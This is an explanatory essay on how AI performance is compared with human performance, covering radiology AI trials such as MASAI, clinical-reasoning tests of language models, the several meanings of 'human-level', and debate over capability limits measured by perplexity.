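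The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 12 × 45 / 1,101, or about half a case, and there would be no overlap about 60% of the time. The radiologists could also see the AI's results while they worked, so the comparison is between AI alone and radiologists with AI. The experts who decided which scans showed bleeding could see both the AI's results and the radiologists' reports, so they may have been more likely to miss a haemorrhage that both had missed.

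Such studies often cannot detect misses shared by all readers. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs read 3,902 brain scans. At least one program flagged eight haemorrhages that both radiologists had missed. But the researchers re-examined only the 385 scans on which at least one of the five readers reported bleeding, so a scan with a haemorrhage that all five missed would count as normal.

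Korean doctors often combine mammograms with ultrasound, which can reveal cancers that both a radiologist and an AI missed on the mammogram. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* used this practice to study 454 women with a second breast cancer.

| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

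If their misses had been unrelated, the AI and the human readers would have missed about 85 of the same cancers, not 145. Error consistency (κ) was about 0.54, far above chance. Some cancers are hard for either to see on a mammogram. Still, there were 104 cancers that only one of the two found, so either could have helped the other.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that such help works comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to either this method or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the AI program Transpara scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them.

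The table combines the detection results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

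| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. A difference in detection this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.002).

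Interval cancers are a check on whether the new method misses dangerous tumours. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by 20% or more, and it did. It did not prove that AI support lowers the rate, although the university's announcement has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a descriptive finding.

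Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Many of the rest might have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, would also raise the sensitivity in the table, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. However, the extra cancers were not all harmless, since they included 21 invasive cancers of aggressive types.

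Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the cancer detection rate in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after it introduced AI. In Germany, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences may have contributed.

### From a team's result to the AI's own ability

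The MASAI trial compared mammogram readings by one or two radiologists using the AI system Transpara with readings by two radiologists without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to recall, so the trial does not show that Transpara is as good as a radiologist.

A team's result can be a poor guide to the AI's own accuracy. In an invented example, a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. Program P finds only 60, but these include 15 of the 20 that the radiologist misses. Program Q finds the same 80 as the radiologist. If the radiologist recognises when a program is right, the team with P finds 95 cancers and the team with Q finds 80, even though P finds fewer than Q on its own.

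Lehnen and colleagues tested Transpara by itself, in a version that the manufacturer says uses the same algorithm as in MASAI. The program found 102 of the 115 cancers, compared with 88 for the average radiologist, but it also flagged more women for further discussion (1,223 compared with 887). The program or at least one of the two radiologists had flagged each of the 115 cancers. The study didn't include interval cancers, so we can't tell how many cancers all three missed. One radiologist plus the program would have found 111 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, though this difference could be due to chance.

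In the brittle-bone study, radiologists were more accurate with the AI's help, even though the AI alone was less accurate than they were. The AI was right on 74.8% of examinations, radiologists alone on 83.4%, and radiologists with the AI's help on 90.7%. Counting single images, radiologists alone gave about 32 false alarms each and the AI gave 31, but radiologists with its help gave only 14. The AI and the radiologists must often have given false alarms on different images. Radiologists often dropped a suspected fracture when they saw that the AI had not marked it, and they ignored many of the AI's false alarms. They had seen the same images at least eight weeks earlier, though, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

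These radiologists had experience with children's X-rays, which probably helped them judge when to overrule the AI. Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Team accuracy can fall even when the AI is as sensitive as a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI did the first of two readings. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity but gave more false alarms. The final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% when both readers were human, even though second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than a human first reader's.

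Taking advantage of different errors also takes work, because someone has to check each disagreement. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024), an AI compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' finished reports and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. Radiologists confirmed 35 of these as relevant misses, or one for every 151 flags. The first check took about three seconds per flag and less than five hours in total. Many false alarms are tolerable if people can dismiss them at a glance, but much less so if each one leads to another scan or a biopsy.

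### Older programs and newer models

Much of this evidence is about older software, even when the papers are recent. The MASAI results of 2026 describe a program that radiologists used in 2021 and 2022, and Lehnen and colleagues used nearly the same version in 2023 and 2024. The brain scans from Moscow date from 2022 to 2024, and Nechaev and colleagues tested a release from January 2024. The British examination study and most of the programs that Zeng and colleagues reviewed are even older. These studies are good evidence that a program and a radiologist with similar scores can make different mistakes, but current programs may have different weaknesses and lower error rates.

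*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, a comparison from June 2026, still found the usual excess of false alarms from AI. One program found 89.2% of lung nodules on CT scans and one radiologist found 90.4%, but the program gave 5.28 false alarms per scan and the radiologist 1.61. A second radiologist found more nodules than either, with 3.56 false alarms per scan.

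General-purpose AI models have improved quickly at radiology. In September 2025, every leading model did worse than radiologists in training on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 deliberately difficult cases. Later that year, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Google's new model had overtaken the trainees.

The second version has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. Models rate how sure they are of each answer and may say they don't know. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758. Many models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, which makes it harder for doctors to know which answers to check. Even the radiologists earned less than half the points, so these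 cases are much harder than a clinic's usual ones. The gap could therefore be smaller, or reversed, on routine images.

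## Language models in clinical reasoning: exam scores and response to new information

In most of medicine, facts about a patient arrive over hours or weeks, and a doctor has to revise the diagnosis as they come in. Exam questions mostly don't test this, because they supply all the relevant facts together. Language models do very well on them. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports a score of 95.84% for GPT-5 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 got 84.1% of 107 questions right, while neurology residents (doctors training in the specialty) averaged 64.9%.

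Models do worse early in a case than when they have complete information. Researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 written cases, presented in stages. According to Medical Economics, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Newer models generally did better. Mass General Brigham reported overall scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

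### Revising a diagnosis as facts arrive

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) recorded a model's diagnosis at six points in each of 181 cases. When a diagnosis was wrong and the model then got a new fact, its next diagnosis was still wrong 272 times out of 330. Some of these were not failures to revise, since one new fact may not be enough to identify a disease. But the model also collected facts poorly. On average, about 41% of its actions in a case produced nothing new.

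*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) separates failures to collect evidence from failures to interpret it. Nine models had to choose among ten possible diagnoses and could commit to one before seeing all the evidence. Many of their errors came from committing too early. Each model corrected 49–78% of these errors when the researchers supplied the evidence it had not waited for, so the models could often interpret the deciding fact once they saw it.

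Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, measured how a model's earlier estimate affects its later ones. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom went on to need a ventilator. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Seeing its own previous estimate increased the model's error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. Zeng and Zhang then changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

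A doctor would also give some weight to an earlier assessment, so not all of those 26 points reflect a mistake. The models were small, and the main one was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. A model that learned more from the new data might rely less on an old estimate, although the larger models in this experiment were not consistently better.

### The script concordance test

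Medical schools can test this kind of revision with a script concordance test, in which examinees read a short case, a working diagnosis and one new fact, then judge how far the fact should change their minds. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with left-sided weakness. The examinee is considering a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream every day. The answers run from −2 (the new fact rules out a stroke, or almost does) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (a stroke is now certain or almost certain).

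Questions on a script concordance test have no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and the panel's answers set the marks (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose 9 of 15 doctors choose 0, 5 choose +1 and 1 chooses +2. An examinee then gets 1 point for answering 0, 5/9 (0.56) for +1, 1/9 (0.11) for +2 and nothing for a negative answer.

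McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified doctors. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives scores for five of the models.

| Model | Script concordance score |
|---|---|
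| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat the students on several of the ten question sets, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Models trained to reason step by step chose −2 and +2 too often. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, McCoy and colleagues were surprised that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, because o1-preview had usually done better on other medical tests.

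About 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a fact that should not change the diagnosis. The models treated these facts as significant 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. Doing so loses points on such a test. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that an examinee who answered 0 to every question would have scored 52–53% on three other script concordance tests. Gemini scored no higher, but the comparison is rough because the questions were different.

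Part of the gap between models and doctors may come from how each uses the scale. Lubarsky and colleagues found that people at every level of training tend to avoid the extreme answers. A model that answers +2 where the panel answers +1 loses marks even though it has the direction right. This can't explain the gap on red herrings, where any answer except 0 gets the direction wrong.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same answers from 985 students against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 against residents, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones. The choice of panel therefore changed the median by up to 3.7 points, almost as much as the difference between o3 and GPT-4o. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with doctors, not what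 happened to patients. If most of the panel overrates a finding, a model that judges it correctly scores lower on that question than doctors who share the panel's mistake.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may score much higher.

### Questions that punish habitual answers

Exam practice may encourage language models to treat every new fact as important and to give the usual answer to a familiar-looking question. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual answer is wrong. In one question, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise the possibility of a brain bleed. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. In response to another question, o1 claimed that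 special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead.

Five doctors averaged 66% on mARC-QA. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and o1 (48%). On the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed, the doctors averaged 36%, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, almost the same as on the whole test. So the questions that were hard for doctors seem to have been no harder than usual for the model, though 20 questions are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. In the mock radiology exams, by contrast, the images that radiologists misread were mostly hard for the AI too.

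Kim and colleagues designed the questions to make language models fail, and they concede that such cases are unlikely in practice. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't show how far models trail doctors on ordinary patients. The models they tested are also about two years old. *MedEinst* (2026), a newer test of the same tendency, includes GPT-5. Some models erred because they never mentioned the deciding fact. GPT-5 more often invented a mechanism that made the fact fit the wrong diagnosis.

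Another team, led by Suhana Bedi, replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the only correct choice in 68 of them. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that the results raised doubts about whether models reason through cases or match patterns they have seen before. For a fair comparison, doctors would need to answer the altered questions too, since people may also find it harder to reject every listed diagnosis than to recognise the right one.

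*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a more extreme result from Pan and colleagues, in which 94% of previously correct answers failed "dynamic robustness tests". If these tests keep changing a question until the model fails, the 94% figure is better evidence that failures are easy to provoke than that they are common in normal use.

### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

Multiple-choice exams also list the right answer among the options, so a test-taker only has to recognise it, whereas a doctor has to think of it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had models write their own recommendations for 100 cases based on real requests for advice from generalists to specialists. For each case, three doctors had rated about 40 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm they would do. These ratings could identify both errors of commission,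 where a model recommended a harmful action, and errors of omission, where it left out a necessary one.

The latest version of the study covers 20 language models, including some from 2026, and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

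Errors of commission were rarer but could be serious. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after a dangerous reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose and referred her to a specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

Some omissions may reflect short answers more than poor judgement. General-purpose models did better when the researchers asked them for complete answers. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor might not have considered part of the question.

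Wu and colleagues also changed details of each case that should not have affected the advice, and every model's performance fell. However, they used each model's worst score across the versions of a case. Adding versions can only lower that score or leave it unchanged, so random variation alone would probably have caused some decline.

### The same model with different users

In a randomised experiment, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. They handled two cases with web search and ordinary medical references but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. They scored higher with access to AI, but doctors who used it still scored below the leading models working alone.

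This is good evidence that models can beat generalists on realistic written cases, since the doctors had their usual references and nearly the same instructions as the models. But the cases favoured the models because they came from questions that generalists had found difficult enough to send to a specialist. The doctors might have done better on a typical day's patients.

The doctors also left many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations out of their plans, and when they used the chat, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding every recommendation from the chat to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the original plans or GPT-5.4's answers in the chat. They take this as a sign that doctors and the model made different mistakes. But most severe errors were omissions, so combining two lists of recommendations would tend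 to raise the score anyway.

How much a model helps therefore depends on its user. Suppose a model that sees a patient's full record would recommend 80 of 100 necessary actions. One doctor pastes in the whole record and adopts nine tenths of the recommendations, so the patient receives 72 of the necessary actions. Another leaves out part of the history, gets 60 of the necessary actions and adopts two thirds of them, so the patient receives 40. Both doctors use the same model, just as each group of opponents faced the same rook-odds chess bot, whose performance rating varied by hundreds of points between groups.

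Unlike chess opponents, users want the model to do well, so training or a better interface could help them. Patients who consult a model directly may have more trouble than these doctors did, because they are less likely to know which symptoms matter.

### Studies in which models beat doctors

Several other studies also favour the models. One in Science tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 diagnostic puzzles published in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and on real emergency department cases. The model consistently outperformed physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). But o1-preview also scored 58.2% on script concordance, below senior residents and attending physicians. The doctors and the scoring differed between the two studies, but together they suggest a model can beat doctors at naming a disease and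 still be worse at judging how much a new fact matters.

NEJM Journal Watch describes a similar result for AMIE, a medical model from Google, on more than 300 of the journal's cases. AMIE saw only the history of the patient's illness, while the doctors, who worked without assistance, also saw test results. AMIE still included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities more often than the doctors did.

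The evaluation of Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator comes closer to testing revision, because the system, which combines several language models, has to collect information, order tests and adjust its hypotheses. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) repeats Microsoft's figures of up to four times the accuracy of doctors and diagnostic costs about 20% lower. But the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, so the system's advantage over doctors in normal practice is probably smaller.

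Journals tend to publish puzzling cases, so these tests have an unusual case mix, and models may have seen some of the cases in training. Doctors did much better than the models in *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, which followed 120 patients at a lung clinic. Their first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 90.8% of patients, compared with 65.0% for ChatGPT-5.2, 63.3% for Microsoft Copilot and 48.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models worked from structured data and chest X-rays, whereas the doctors could presumably also question and examine the patients. Physicians also made the reference diagnoses, so any mistakes that doctors share would have counted in their favour.

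*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric appointments. Whether the experts or the models did better depended on the measure. On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts scored 37 points higher than the strongest specialised medical model. The best models were rated higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour, choice of treatment and expressed empathy, but the experts were better at interviewing the patient.

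## What "human-level" can mean

People use "human-level" in at least seven ways, and a system can be human-level in one sense but not in another. KataGo, for instance, plays ordinary games of Go much better than the best professionals but loses to an amateur who has studied its mistakes.

### Averages and percentiles

"Human-level" most often means that a system's average result equals that of a named group of people. To show this, researchers have to test the system and the people on the same cases, or have the system play enough games against the group. Without draws, it takes about 200 games to tell an even match from a lead of 50 Elo points. The result holds only for that group and those conditions. The rook-odds chess bot performed at 2909 in blitz against elite grandmasters and at 2321 in slow games against a weaker field. In medicine, a doctor and a program that tie on one mix of cases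 may not tie on another.

A percentile ranks the system within a population. AlphaStar's Terran agent ranked above 99.86% of the active StarCraft II players on the European server, or roughly 130th out of 90,000. Among the best 200 players on that server, the same agent would rank at about the 35th percentile.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) builds a scale from percentiles. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI about as versatile as people.

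| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are fluent in English. They rate narrow and general systems separately. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most tasks, not all. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging among general systems and the game-playing program AlphaZero as Superhuman among narrow ones.

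This scale is much clearer than the phrase "human-level" alone, but it still ranks systems by their usual performance. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are public Go programs modelled on AlphaZero and its predecessor. They would beat almost anyone in a normal game but have lost to people who know how to capture rings of stones. Whether they outperform 100% of humans depends on whether those people are included in the comparison.

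### At least human at everything

In a stricter sense, a human-level system is at least as good as people at every task. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, points out that such a system would be far better than people overall. If an AI's skills develop at different rates, most of them will be well past human level by the time the last one reaches it. In 2015, for example, a machine that met this standard would also have been much better than people at arithmetic.

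Models in 2026 are similarly uneven. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, yet it got most of HumanSightBench's counting questions wrong. By the time models count objects as well as people do, they may be even further ahead in other areas.

Hardly anyone would meet such a standard either. If it required at least median ability in 20 unrelated skills, a person's chance of passing would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so more would pass, but most still wouldn't.

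To apply this meaning, researchers need a complete list of tasks and a human result for each. A single trivial exception can keep a system from counting as human-level. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, gives the example of customers who prefer human waiters. Their preference could stop AI from fully matching people at that job without making much difference to anything else. AI Impacts also warns that the effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before any system meets the definition.

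One could instead call a system human-level if it is "competitive with a human", with some skills above human level and others below. AI Impacts considers this hard to define usefully. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but nobody would call the microscope superhuman in the relevant sense.

### Serious mistakes and a pair of bounds

"Human-level" can also describe a system's worst results, meaning that it makes no serious mistake a competent person would avoid. Human robustness in Go is a version of this standard. No number of successes can prove that a system meets it, though one repeatable failure shows that it doesn't. If a test of n independent cases finds no serious mistakes, then at 95% confidence the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 cases.

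Ordinary testing can miss a rare weakness. KataGo's creator thought that large rings of stones probably matter in at most one in 1,000 normal games of Go. Even at that rate, a test of 1,000 games would have a 37% chance of including no such game. An opponent who knows about the weakness, however, can create a ring in almost every game.

People also make serious mistakes, so it is more useful to compare how often people and AI make them than to require that a human-level system make none. The radiology reports in the Danish chest X-ray study missed 14 critical findings, so the radiologists themselves would not meet that requirement. The AI tool in that study made serious mistakes more often than the reports when its overall sensitivity matched theirs, but not at a more sensitive cut-off.

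A forum commenter proposed a pair of bounds for game-playing programs like AlphaStar, as an alternative to a single rating. The upper bound is the strongest player whom the program beats in over 40% of games, and the lower bound is the weakest player who beats the program in over 60% of games. The commenter called both percentages semi-arbitrary.

If Elo ratings predicted every pairing correctly and there were no draws, the two bounds would nearly coincide. A player rated 70 points above a program would score 60% against it, and the program would score 40%, since 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70. If the lower bound is far below the upper one, as it is for KataGo, the program has a weakness that a single rating does not reflect.

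The lower bound can only fall as more people look for weaknesses, so a high bound may mean only that few have tried. Luck can also make the bound too low. If 1,000 people each play five games, with a 30% chance of winning each game, about 31 of them will win at least four. The definition therefore needs a minimum number of games, and ideally a second match to confirm the result.

### Replacing a person or passing for one

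For employers, a human-level system is usually one that can take over a person's role with equally good results at the same cost. The best evidence is a trial in the role itself. The MASAI trial tested AI this way in breast screening, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial showed that AI could replace many second readings, not that it could replace a radiologist.

Cost matters because an AI might match a person at an enormous price. Grace notes that people often imagine human-level AI "at any cost" and "at human cost" arriving together, although the first could come years earlier. If an AI could do a job for 1,000 times a worker's pay and its price halved every year, it would take about ten years to become as cheap as the worker. AI Impacts also asks how to classify a system that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. The system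 would not be human-level if the term required equal quality.

The remaining meaning is that people can't tell the system from a person, as in the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. This is the only one of the seven meanings that requires human-like mistakes, so a system can fail by being too good. The chess program Maia, rated only about 1100, passed for human almost as often as a real person did. Full-strength Stockfish is far better at chess but passed much less often.

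Passing may also have few practical consequences. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" while daily life continued much as before. The result also depends on who the judges are and how long they have. The chess players had little chance in eight blitz games to notice habits that might have shown up over a hundred.

### Choosing and equipping the people

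All seven meanings depend on which people the AI is compared with. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance alongside AI models. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons, and published a checklist for researchers.

The choice of people tested can by itself determine whether a model counts as human-level. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of difficult science questions and tested two groups of highly educated people on it. Those with or working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over half an hour per question on average. A model that scored 50% would be above the non-expert baseline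 and below the expert one.

The human baseline also depends on how familiar people are with the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by how long people take to do the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix software problems. The same task could therefore count as one hour of human work or most of a day's.

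Many human baselines also come from small samples. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench's trick questions, 1.8 points more than Claude Fable. If individual scores typically differed from the average by 8 points, the standard error of the nine-person average would be about 2.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

People can score below their ability when they have little incentive to try or lack their usual resources. Only the top three of DeepStack's poker opponents won prizes, so the others had little reason to keep trying. Microsoft compared its diagnostic system with doctors who worked without their usual help from colleagues and references. Testing doctors alone may be a fair way to measure what they know, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how well they do with that help.

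### Whether to keep the term

The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* argues for dropping the term because it suggests a single kind of ability with an important threshold at the human level. An AI can be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian, and nothing special has to happen when it overtakes the median person. Readers may also assume that a human-level machine has to be conscious. One commenter defended the term as meaning roughly the 10th to 100th percentile of human ability at the tasks being discussed. By that standard, bots for the board game Diplomacy were human-level because they beat many players but not the best.

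That commenter also found the term useful in hypothetical discussions of systems that are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than people overall. This use works best if skills mostly rise together, so that one number describes most of what a system can do. There is some evidence that they do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, which makes little sense unless models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

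Even if models' skills rise together, people may not fit anywhere on the same scale. Suppose three successive models score 60, 80 and 95 on mathematics and 20, 40 and 60 on vision, while people score 70 on mathematics and 95 on vision. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but people come between the first two models on mathematics and beat all three on vision. A single scale would rank the models correctly, but we couldn't sensibly use it to say which one is human-level.

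Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that general human-like ability is the wrong goal for AI. They think people seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess compared with other people but not compared with a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that each popular definition fails at least one of these tests. They reject the definition by Morris and colleagues as infeasible because it requires high performance across a wide range of tasks rather than the ability to learn them.

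Goldfeder and colleagues propose as an alternative an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people's limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

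They are right that adaptation deserves its own measurement, since a short explanation could teach a person the defence that KataGo had not fully learned after more than a year of training. Their case for specialisation is weaker. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does best on every possible problem. The theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern. Real tasks share a lot of structure, so one system may still learn many of them well. Their alternative also has the same difficulties as human baselines, since someone still has to decide which tasks are important and which people the AI must exceed.

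For published results, it makes more sense to keep the term but always name the task, the comparison group and the conditions. "Human-level at finding fractures" is too vague for a hospital to check against its own patients, but it can check "as sensitive as 26 recently qualified radiologists on ten mock examinations, with more false alarms". The shorthand does less harm in conversations about the distant future, because there are no results yet to misread.

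### A limit relative to people

The choice of meaning also affects policy. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as the reason both to build AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

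Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, called the loss. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the company measures it on its own internal source code. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

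Comparing perplexity with IQ is misleading. An IQ score ranks someone within a human population, so a score of 130 means they did better than about 98% of it. Perplexity scores aren't ranked against people. People are also poor at next-token prediction, the task that perplexity measures. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even relatively small language models. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago. A limit on perplexity would be set relative to earlier models, and someone would still have to work out how it relates to human performance.

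Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that the loss describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

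| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. A ban on models with a capability score above 140 would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

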